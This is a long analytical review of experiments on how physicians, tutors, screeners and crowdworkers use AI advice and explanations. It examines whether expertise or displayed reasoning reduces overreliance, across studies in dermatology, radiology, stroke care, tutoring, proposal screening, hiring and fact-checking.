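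Dermatologists may respond differently from primary care physicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. This result does not fit a rule that experts do best without explanations.

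### Did physicians resist the AI's errors?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points with any display, and none of the changes was significant. Laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6 to 21.1 points. Xu and colleagues infer that the physicians relied on their own training instead of the AI's mistaken advice.

The physicians' accuracy could not have fallen much, though. If their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases where the AI was wrong, the same rate as overall, their accuracy in those cases could have dropped by at most 11.5 points. Given the number of physicians who answered first and the two or three wrong predictions each saw, perhaps 20 to 30 right answers across all four displays could have become wrong.

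When the AI was wrong, laypeople gave up about 30% of their right answers with explanations and 21% with the prediction only. If physicians had been as easy to mislead, their accuracy would have fallen by 3.5 points with explanations and 2.4 points with the prediction only. In a sample this small, those losses would be hard to distinguish from no change.

The scoring also fails to capture much of the harm that bad advice could do to physicians' diagnoses. Laypeople have only two options, so switching to the AI's wrong answer always means giup a right one. Physicians can replace one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI without changing their score. They also have three spaces to fill, so they can add the AI's suggestion without removing anything. Measuring how often the AI misled physicians would require counting every time they adopted one of its wrong diagnoses, including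 when they were already wrong.

The physicians also made limited use of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, but copying its prediction every time would have made them right in about 79%. If all of their improvement came from cases where the AI was right, they put its correct diagnosis first in only about three in ten of the cases where they hadn't already chosen it. They included it somewhere in their list about two thirds of the time, which suggests that many treated it as a possibility to consider. So some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to put the AI's suggestion first.

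These results don't show that the physicians were easy to mislead. A task on which they scored 60% or 70% alone would have been a fairer test, because a drop would have been visible.

### Medical students on the same task

The medical students and physicians diagnosed cases from the same set, with the same kinds of display. Comparing these two groups therefore avoids the most serious problem with comparing physicians and laypeople, and it gives the study's best evidence that training protects people from an AI's mistakes.

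Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants with more knowledge of skin disease (p = 0.005).

But someone can meet this definition without following the AI at all. A physician who ignores the AI's advice and is right 11.5% of the time has roughly a 74% chance of misdiagnosing all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and would usually count as deferential. A layperson who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has only a 9% chance of misjudging both photographs the AI got wrong.

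A small difference in knowledge could therefore produce the gap between students and physicians. If both groups ignored the AI, and the students' unaided accuracy was about 8.4% instead of 11.5%, the share of "deferential" students would be 6.7 points higher. The result is compatible with physicians being better at spotting bad advice, but we would also see it if they just knew a little more dermatology.

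The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% against 72.5% among laypeople). The researchers infer that the people who most need help are the most vulnerable to being misled. That may be true, but people who know less are also more likely to miss the cases the AI gets wrong, and so to be labelled deferential, even if they ignore its advice.

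The preprint does not show resilience rising steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI says it "scaled directly" with experience. The share of deferential participants was 16.4 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years of experience than among those with one to three years (p = 0.024). It was only 4.0 points lower among those with five to ten years and 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20 years, and neither of these differences was significant.

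The student comparison also cannot show whether expertise changes the effect of explanations, because it combines all four displays. The researchers say in their discussion that language-model explanations misled students more easily than physicians, but the 6.7-point result is about AI advice in general.

### Seeing the advice before or after answering

In half of the experimental conditions, participants first answered with the AI's advice in view, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Xu and colleagues found that this order increased the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 points across displays, although none of the increases was significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, for those who saw language-model explanations.

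If that increase is real, it qualifies the claim that expertise protects people. A physician who has already made a diagnosis can compare the AI's reasoning with it, but one who reads the explanation first may look for the features it mentions and never form an independent view. The label is also more trustworthy here than in the student comparison, because physicians were randomly assigned to the two orders and so should have similar knowledge in both.

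But the raw difference of 19 points fell to 12.1 after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, and was not significant (p = 0.150). When the AI gave only a prediction, the adjusted difference was close to zero. Explanations may therefore be what makes early advice risky for physicians, but the groups were too small to establish this.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their data on final accuracy neither support nor contradict this advice. After seeing the AI's suggestions, laypeople were about equally accurate whether or not they had answered first (p = 0.650), and so were physicians (p = 0.572). For physicians, the confidence interval for the effect of answering first runs from 9 points worse to 5 points better, so it could help or hurt by a meaningful amount.

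## Radiology and stroke care: differences among physicians

A 59-year-old woman came to an emergency department with four days of pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, masses in her liver, swollen lymph nodes and diseased vertebrae. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that begins inside the eye, and it had spread.

Her case was one of 20 in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 three different prompts for each case. When told only to diagnose the patient, it wrote three short paragraphs that ended with metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. When told to explain step by step, it went through the symptoms, scans and history and arrived at metastatic ocular melanoma. When told to list and explain diagnoses, it ranked five, with metastatic carcinoma first, and did not include melanoma.

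Unlike the dermatology study, this one tested only specialists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI, 24 to see the short diagnosis, 30 to see the ranked list and 23 to see the chain of thought. Everyone typed their diagnoses in their own words.

The short diagnosis averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chain of thought. It sometimes gave reasons, as it did for the woman with melanoma. The chain of thought's 7.2-point advantage over the short diagnosis is more than twice the 2.8 points that dermatologists gained from explanations in the eye-tracking study.

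The experiment is also older than the journal article's November 2025 date suggests. The same results appear in a March 2025 preprint, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025), and the experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024.

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think the chain of thought worked by helping physicians judge whether the diagnosis was correct. A press release from LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of them work, makes a similar claim and adds that short answers can lead to misplaced confidence. If the chain of thought did help in this way, radiologists should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses with it than with the short diagnosis. The table shows how often their answers matched GPT-4's, counting only the first item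 for the ranked list.

| | Short diagnosis | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
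| Radiologists' gain over no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the chain of thought as with the short diagnosis, even though every wrong diagnosis in the chain-of-thought group came with a faulty explanation. Spitzer and colleagues describe adherence as more selective with the chain of thought based on a comparison with the ranked list, the only comparison in which it looks more selective.

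Given the group sizes, only one split of the cases reproduces the published percentages, and it also shows where the 7.2 points came from. On that split, radiologists followed 92.4% of correct diagnoses when they saw the chain of thought and 88.9% when they saw the short diagnosis. They followed 30.4% and 28.3% of incorrect diagnoses, respectively.

In the chain-of-thought group, GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases and radiologists accepted 92.4% of its right diagnoses, so they got 73.9% of all cases right by following it. In the short-diagnosis group, the figures were 75% and 88.9%, which gives 66.7%. This 7.2-point difference is the chain-of-thought group's entire advantage, because the cases where GPT-4 was wrong added about the same amount to both groups' scores. About 4.4 points come from GPT-4 being right on one more case out of 20, and the other 2.8 from radiologists accepting right diagnoses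 more often.

The chain of thought could still help physicians slightly in catching errors. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases with the chain of thought and five with the short diagnosis, and they were not all the same cases. Even if every judgment were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from a 10-point decrease in wrong acceptances to a 14-point increase with the chain of thought.

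GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so any display that made them agree with it more would probably have raised their scores.

### What survives the adjustments

Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways to separate the effect of the display from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. In one model, they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and each explanation was correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the short diagnosis (p = 0.016), and 2.8 times as high as with the ranked list (p < 0.001).

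The first of these figures probably makes the chain of thought look better than it is. By the same reconstruction, half of its correct diagnoses came with faulty explanations, compared with 2 of 15 for the short diagnosis. Longer reasoning has more room for mistakes, so mistakes are part of the format. Adjusting for them estimates how well the chain of thought would do if its explanations were correct as often as the short ones.

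The analysis restricted to cases with equally correct output avoids this problem, but judging by the percentages, it covers only eight cases. Radiologists scored 77.6% on them without AI, 89.6% with the short diagnosis, 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the ranked list. The 4.4-point difference between the chain of thought and the short diagnosis was not significant. Given these high scores, GPT-4 was almost certainly right on all eight cases, so the analysis cannot test whether reasoning helps people catch errors.

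Other adjustments are less informative. When the researchers controlled for output length, answer length and time taken, the advantage over the short diagnosis shrank to 2.5 points. But length is nearly inseparable from format, and reading time may be part of how the reasoning helps. For the analysis that controlled for physicians' experience and skills, the paper reports the same estimate, interval and p-value (7.0 points, −0.9 to 14.9, p = 0.081) for two different comparisons, so it is unclear whether the advantage over the short diagnosis remained significant.

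The most defensible reading is that step-by-step reasoning made radiologists somewhat more willing to accept right diagnoses but not noticeably more willing to accept wrong ones. That would be a benefit, though smaller than 7.2 points and of a different kind from the one the researchers propose.

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), explanations in words also had a drawback for less specialized physicians, leading to significant overreliance on the AI. Adding a heat map reduced this overreliance. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 20 cases with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with an explanation in words and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

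Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI was wrong, poor explanations helped participants notice the error, while accurate ones misled them. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanation highly. So physicians can use displayed reasoning to catch errors, provided the error is visible in the reasoning. This makes it more puzzling that the radiologists in Spitzer's study did no better with the chain of thought when its explanations were faulty. The two studies used different AI systems and kinds of explanation, so we cannot tell from comparing them how much specialist training matters.

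### Why a ranked list drew more wrong acceptances

In differential diagnosis, a physician lists the plausible conditions and rules them out one by one. This is standard practice and is meant to prevent premature conclusions. GPT-4's lists followed the same form, with a short justification for each condition. Yet when the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases.

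Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes the search look complete. They cite Baruch Fischhoff's research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. People tended to overlook causes that the diagram left out. In the melanoma case, for example, the list gave sensible reasons for rejecting lymphoma, sarcoma and two other conditions. A radiologist could check each rejection, but those checks would not reveal that melanoma was missing. A chain of thought about a single diagnosis does not appear to cover the alternatives, so a doubtful reader has to think of some.

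This can't be the whole explanation, because the right diagnosis came first on 13 of the 20 lists and second on another three. On those three, the radiologists only had to choose the second item over the first, without thinking of an alternative themselves. The order may have swayed them, although GPT-4 did not calculate probabilities to produce it.

The figures may also exaggerate how much the list misled people. The researchers did not collect answers before showing the advice, and some radiologists might have written "metastatic carcinoma" without it, since it is a natural answer for a patient with tumors in several organs. GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases with the list and four or five in the other formats, and the additional errors may have been unusually plausible.

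Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so their own impressions would not have warned them about the list.

### Did experience change the benefit?

Spitzer and colleagues report that the effects were largely consistent across levels of experience and specialization. When they split the radiologists at 12 years of radiology experience, the chain-of-thought group tended to do best among both the less and the more experienced. General radiologists did better with the chain of thought than with the short diagnosis, but the difference narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test (p = 0.0504). Subspecialists working on cases from their own field scored 13.0 points higher with the chain of thought than with no AI, and 7.9 points higher with the short diagnosis than with no AI.

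These results rule out only a very large moderating effect. The 7.2-point advantage has a standard error of about 3.5 points in the full sample. Splitting the sample in half raises the standard error to about 5 points in each half, and to about 7 for the difference between the halves. The benefit of reasoning would therefore have to differ by about 14 points between newer and more experienced radiologists to reach significance. The comparison by specialty is weaker still, because at least 22 people counted as both generalists and subspecialists.

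In an earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared physicians whose expertise differed more. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine; the latter often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in it. The researchers believed nobody had yet tested whether explanations affect physicians differently depending on their expertise. The study predates the use of language models for this purpose, and its explanations were arrows pointing to the abnormality.

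Each physician reviewed eight cases, half with arrows and half without, and the analysis included six of them. The arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 points (p = 0.042) and radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 points (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues concluded that the non-radiologists benefited considerably.

But their statistical model did not test whether expertise changed the effect of the arrows. Judging from the p-values, the 2.3-point difference between the groups' gains has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance could easily explain it. The radiologists even seem to have gained more when the effect is measured in odds instead of percentage points. With arrows on advice labeled as coming from an AI, the non-radiologists scored 86.8% and the radiologists 94.6%. If the average gains apply to that advice, the arrows multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.5 for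 the non-radiologists and 1.7 for the radiologists.

All of the advice was also correct, and the researchers counted participants as accurate when they said they agreed with it. The arrows could have produced the same result just by making people more likely to agree. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to study an ideal case, and they point out that physicians in their earlier study, which used the same X-rays, often failed to reject wrong advice.

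Later research on clinicians has not settled even the average effect of explanations. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of how explanations affected performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Much of the relevant variation may also be among people with the same job title. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students, and the researchers suggest that the newly qualified ones may have performed much like final-year students.

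### Stroke care and the question of a ceiling

Physicians treating an ischemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain, must quickly decide whether to dissolve the clot with a drug, remove it through a catheter or give standard medical treatment. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system to support this decision. One component summarized the patient's record, another reasoned through four steps based on clinical guidelines, and a third restricted the answer to four options.

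Twelve physicians judged cases from a Shanghai hospital with or without the system. Five were junior, five senior and two experts. With support, they saw a recommended treatment, the type of stroke and the reasoning. Accuracy on treatment rose from 73.1% to 88.6% overall, and these groups gained most:

| Physicians | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior non-specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% | +24.6 points |
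| Senior non-specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% | +18.3 points |
| Junior specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% | +16.6 points |

No physician saw the recommendation without the reasoning, so these gains reflect the combined effect of both, and seeing the reasoning may have contributed little. The system was 83% accurate on the earlier cases that Yan and colleagues used to develop and test it, and the final accuracy of all three groups was within about two percentage points of that. If the system did equally well on the new cases, physicians who copied every recommendation would have got much the same result.

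The precision of the results is also hard to judge. According to the paper, a single physician evaluated each of the 161 cases, but the interval around the main effect is about as narrow as one would expect if all twelve physicians had judged every case, making nearly 2,000 decisions in total.

The experts' estimated gains were positive but not significant. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, which is plausible, but with only two experts, the study could easily have missed a substantial gain. The experts may also have been about as accurate as the system. If so, they would still have had errors to correct, but following the system more often would have helped only if they could tell when it was right.

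Experts may also be too quick to dismiss good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, physicians looked for signs of disease in the esophagus. Non-experts were more likely than experts to fix a mistake after the AI made a correct suggestion. Experts were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with them (p = 0.042 for both comparisons), which a ceiling effect cannot explain.

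Studies of AI support more often find that less experienced physicians gain the most, as *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports in its review of fracture detection. An exception is *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, which tested physicians and students on middle-ear infections with simulated AI advice that was right 86% of the time. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate and made the best use of the advice. Medical students were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right.

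If a ceiling effect limits experts' gains, they should gain more on harder cases, and some evidence suggests they do. The radiologists in Gaube's study benefited much more from the arrows on the most difficult X-ray than on the others, although this is a single case picked out after the fact. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had plenty of room to improve, because the reported results imply that those without AI scored between about 62% and 68%. Subspecialists in that study gained 13 points from the chain of thought on cases in their own field, about as much as the junior stroke specialists gained from their system.

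## Tutoring, proposal screening and hiring: when knowing more does not help

Under the guidelines in *AI Knows Best?*, effective praise from a tutor names something specific the student did and credits effort instead of talent, so "good job" is weak praise. Whether a sentence qualifies as effective can be hard to judge. Two senior tutors who labeled 216 examples for the study agreed well but not perfectly, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

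The researchers then asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge examples like these. Each person judged 20 with no AI and 20 with each of four AI displays: GPT-4's label alone, the label with written reasoning, the label with key phrases highlighted, and the label with both. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 examples with each display. The study therefore has both the answer-only display and the fixed accuracy needed to test the effect of seeing the AI's reasoning.

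The researchers concluded that novices gain by following an AI that is usually right, while experienced tutors override its correct suggestions and miss that benefit. In their subtitle, they call this a "paradox of expertise". The table shows percentages, with tutors first and crowdworkers second.

| Display | Right overall | Wrong where the AI was wrong | Wrong where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
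| No AI | 69.6 / 71.4 | 51.6 / 53.6 | 25.1 / 22.3 |
| Label only | 70.3 / 74.2 | 66.0 / 75.5 | 20.6 / 13.4 |
| Label and reasoning | 72.6 / 74.8 | 75.0 / 79.7 | 15.6 / 11.5 |
| Label and highlights | 70.7 / 76.2 | 65.4 / 79.2 | 20.2 / 9.9 |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 72.9 / 76.8 | 71.8 / 83.9 | 16.0 / 8.3 |
| Average of all five | 71.2 / 74.7 | 66.0 / 74.4 | 19.5 / 13.1 |

### Were the tutors experts at this task?

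The tutors' results would show a paradox of expertise only if the tutors knew more than the crowdworkers, and the first row of the table gives no sign that they did. Without AI, the tutors were right slightly less often. On the examples that GPT-4 mislabeled, both groups were wrong a little more than half the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. The tutors may have been better at tutoring, but they had no evident advantage in catching this AI's mistakes. Everyone had also just completed the same training module on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors started with.

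The tutors made fewer mistakes than the crowdworkers when GPT-4 was wrong, but more when it was right. Compared with having no AI, seeing GPT-4's label raised the crowdworkers' error rate by 21.9 percentage points on the examples it had mislabeled and lowered it by 8.9 points on the others. For tutors, the error rate rose by 14.4 points and fell by 4.5. The tutors followed the AI less in both cases, and there is no sign that they were better at telling when it was wrong.

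The gain from AI was about 4 points for crowdworkers and 2 for tutors, averaged over the four displays. That difference was not significant (p = 0.341), although the researchers ran the test as if each person's five scores came from different people, which may have made it less sensitive. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the crowdworkers, and the researchers recruited whoever was conveniently available. Differences in age, experience with online tasks or familiarity with AI could explain why one group followed the labels more.

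Both groups would have scored 80% by copying GPT-4 every time, which is higher than either group scored with any display. If the AI had been less accurate, the tutors' reluctance to follow it might have helped them outscore the other group.

### Written reasoning and the tutors' reserve

Adding written reasoning increased overreliance across the two groups (p = 0.004) and reduced underreliance (p = 0.004). Highlights did not significantly change either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, because the gains on GPT-4's correct labels and the losses on its wrong ones roughly canceled.

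The tutors' results changed most. They were wrong on 66.0% of the examples GPT-4 had mislabeled when they saw only the label, and on 75.0% when they also saw the reasoning, close to the crowdworkers' 79.7%. With the reasoning, they also rejected fewer correct labels, and their accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The two groups no longer differed significantly in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance when they saw the reasoning.

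When reasoning was shown, the tutors' overreliance rose by 9.0 points and the crowdworkers' by 4.2, but this difference is too uncertain to show that reasoning harms professionals more. Judging from the published standard deviations, the 4.8-point difference has a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points, and the researchers report no test of it. Each person also saw only four mislabeled examples per display, so a single judgment changed their rate by 25 points.

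When the display already had highlights, adding reasoning raised overreliance by 6.4 points among tutors and 4.7 among crowdworkers, and the gap between the groups remained at 12 points. So reasoning seems to have made both groups defer more to the AI, and the near-disappearance of the gap in one display without highlights may be chance.

People spent little time on the reasoning. Tutors took about 10 seconds per example when they saw the reasoning, compared with about 6 when they saw only the label. Crowdworkers took about 12 seconds, compared with about 7. The extra time is enough to read a few lines, but probably not to weigh them against the guidelines.

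None of this counts against the prerequisite hypothesis, that people need expertise to use displayed reasoning. Neither group showed the knowledge needed to catch GPT-4's errors, and both responded to reasoning as novices would under that hypothesis. A better test would select tutors who had already proved more accurate than crowdworkers at judging praise.

### Screening proposals for a health competition

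MIT Solve runs annual competitions for projects that address social problems. In 2024, its global health equity challenge attracted more entries than its judges could study closely, so volunteers and staff first screened out the weak ones. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied this stage in an experiment where 228 screeners judged 48 entries. The screeners made some decisions without AI, some with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale.

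The researchers thought experts might find flaws in a rationale and dismiss the recommendation, or might understand the rationale better and use it more. Neither happened to a noticeable degree. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. The researchers report consistent effects for 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

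But their "experts" were people affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, financial sponsors or reviewers. A sponsor may know little about global health, and a community screener could be a nurse. As in the tutoring study, "expert" refers to a role. The finding suggests that a connection with the organization gave little protection against a persuasive rationale, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of knowing the subject.

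The type of criterion mattered more than the type of screener. Adding a rationale significantly changed how often people followed the AI on subjective criteria, such as novelty, but not on objective criteria, which rest on measurable facts. Rationales therefore had their clearest influence where screeners had the least to check them against. The substitution hypothesis depends on reasoning that people can check, and they can check very little in a judgment that an idea is not novel enough.

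Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. Close reading may have helped them spot mistakes, or those who already disagreed may have been looking for support. The researchers allow for both explanations.

### What happened to good proposals

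Agreeing with the recommendations more often is harmless if they are right, so later versions of the research compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the newest version, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales made screeners particularly likely to follow advice to reject, so the screeners turned down more entries that the panel would have advanced. Wright quotes the researchers as calling this increase substantial but gives no figure.

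In an earlier conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported that people with either kind of AI help outperformed people working alone. In both versions, rationales increased compliance but did not improve on the recommendation alone. The versions seem to differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no recommendation.

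More than two thirds of the 228 participants were community screeners, but Wright describes the group as experienced evaluators, which makes the result sound like a failure of experts. The standard for a correct decision is also less firm than in dermatology, where a lesion either is a melanoma or isn't. Lane and colleagues stressed in the first version of their paper that creative evaluation often has no correct answer. A rejection counts as wrong here if the screener disagreed with the panel.

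Even so, the asymmetry matters at this stage of a competition because later judges can still reject a weak entry that a screener passes, but may never see a good one that the screener rejects. The conference version adds that rationales may lead people to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. A screener with unusual knowledge would be most useful for those entries.

According to the newest version, rationales suppress useful disagreement because people read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry. In an eye-tracking study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations also drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging, but did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. People may therefore often read an explanation instead of checking, but this does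 not always make them agree more.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

The tutors and screeners had much the same material as the AI, but professionals often have information that the AI lacks. A physician has seen how the patient walked into the room, and a manager has spoken to the candidate. An expert could use such information to improve on the AI's advice, even without better general knowledge.

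Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether showing an AI's reasoning interferes with this. They had 752 crowdworkers decide whether to hire fictional candidates scored from 1 to 5 on education, experience and personality fit. Participants first studied ten past hiring decisions. Then, for each new candidate, they made a choice, saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

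For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a personality fit score, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. By design, participants were less accurate than the AI when they lacked the score and more accurate when they had it.

In one example, a candidate has the lowest score for education and a middling 3 for experience. In its reasoning, the AI cites the employer's rejection of someone with the same experience and a much better education score of 4, so it recommends against hiring. That is a fair argument from two scores. But the formula that determined the right answers gave education a weight of 1 and personality fit a weight of 1.5, so two extra points for personality fit would make up for the three-point deficit in education. Someone who checked every step of the reasoning would find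 nothing wrong with it, because the problem is that it leaves out personality fit.

Participants saw no reasoning, a brief version with one argument, or an extensive version with three.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, person also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from knowing personality fit | +18.2 points | +16.2 points | +15.0 points |

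The second row has the clearest result. Although participants knew that the AI lacked an important fact, those who saw its reasoning agreed with it about 4 percentage points more often (p < 0.001 for both versions). They had already committed to their own answer, so they were not simply using the AI to avoid thinking about the candidate.

"Crowds out" is a strong description of the third row, since participants who saw reasoning still got 82% to 89% of the benefit that the others got from their private information. Some of the shortfall probably arose only because they started higher and had less to gain. The benefit is measured as the difference between the two phases, and Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when following the AI was a good idea.

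The researchers also argue that people who saw reasoning didn't reduce their trust enough once they had the extra score. Their agreement with the AI fell by about 9 points, compared with 11.5 for those who saw no reasoning. The difference is in the same direction but looks much smaller when measured as the odds of agreeing, which fell by a factor of 2.3 without reasoning, 2.1 with the brief version and 2.2 with the extensive one.

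The displayed reasoning was more one-sided than a model's raw chain of thought. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model condense the original into three arguments for the final decision and told it to write as if still working out the answer. Raw reasoning often contains doubts and reversals that might have reminded participants of what the AI didn't know, so the result applies best to systems that show a tidy summary.

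### Would experts protect their own knowledge better?

Chen and colleagues did not test experts. About 61% of their participants reported some hiring experience, but the private information was a number on the screen that anyone could read, regardless of experience.

An expert's private knowledge may be harder to defend. A physician who senses that a patient looks unwell has no obvious way to tell how much that impression should count against a paragraph of argument, whereas participants in the experiment could learn from past cases how much personality fit mattered. But experts may trust such impressions more than a crowdworker trusts a score. Chen and colleagues suggest that professionals might be less easily swayed because they are confident in what they know, or more easily swayed if the AI uses authoritative language from their field.

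The first possibility has some support from research that looked at advice but not at the reasoning behind it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied professionals who regularly make forecasts. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, these professionals valued algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. The caution that would keep experts from discarding what only they know also leads them to underrely on good advice.

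Similarly, the tutors rejected more of GPT-4's correct labels than the crowdworkers did, though they knew no more about the task. Underreliance may therefore come from feeling like an expert as much as from being one. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confidence in one's own competence is the main cause, so they measured perceived expertise. In their experiment on financial decisions, self-rated experts accepted advice about half as often as everyone else when the AI always gave advice.

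Some of those refusals were reasonable. Each financial problem had two good options, and if a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other. Participants who kept their choice lost nothing. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't separate harmful underreliance from a reasonable unwillingness to swap one good option for another. In an exploratory analysis, though, the researchers found that letting the AI withhold some advice made self-rated experts more likely to accept advice that would have improved their decision.

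They attribute this to effort. A confident person has to reconcile each recommendation with their own view, and may tire of doing so even when the advice is sound. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments found this so burdensome that they stopped using the AI's results in their final judgments.

If effort were the main reason for underreliance, professionals should reject more correct advice when it takes longer to read. The tutors spent about four more seconds on each example when they saw reasoning, yet they rejected fewer correct labels. But they judged only 20 examples with each display, which may be too few for the effort to matter. A radiologist may see such advice all day for months. The experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues does not settle the question either, because all the advice in it came with an explanation.

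## Fact-checking and legal advice: claims that must be checked against sources

Joe Torre's 2,326 wins as a manager rank fifth in major-league baseball history, according to Wikipedia. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue for and against the false claim that he ranks third. ChatGPT wrote that Wikipedia ranked Torre third when arguing for the claim, and that he ranked fifth when arguing against it. Readers can't tell from the two arguments which rank is right, but they could check in a minute with a list of managers ranked by wins.

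A reader who knows enough calculus can find a mistake in an integral by reading the working. Close reading is not enough for factual and legal claims, because an argument can be valid at every step and still fail if a source is wrong, missing or invented. Checking a source sometimes takes no expertise, as with Torre, but it can take a good deal when the reader has to know where to look and what the source means.

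### Explanations or the passages behind them

Si and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and verifying each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw a ChatGPT explanation that included a verdict. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw arguments for both sides. The explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims, but the experiment used GPT-3.5 in 2023, so it doesn't show what current AI systems can do.

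People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. They took about 1 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with passages. The table splits people's accuracy by whether the ordinary explanation was right, including for people who did not see it.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
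| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Explanations and passages led to nearly the same average result, but in very different ways. If people's reactions stayed the same, explanations would work better than passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. Today's systems would probably exceed that rate on claims like these, but people would then be more exposed to the remaining errors.

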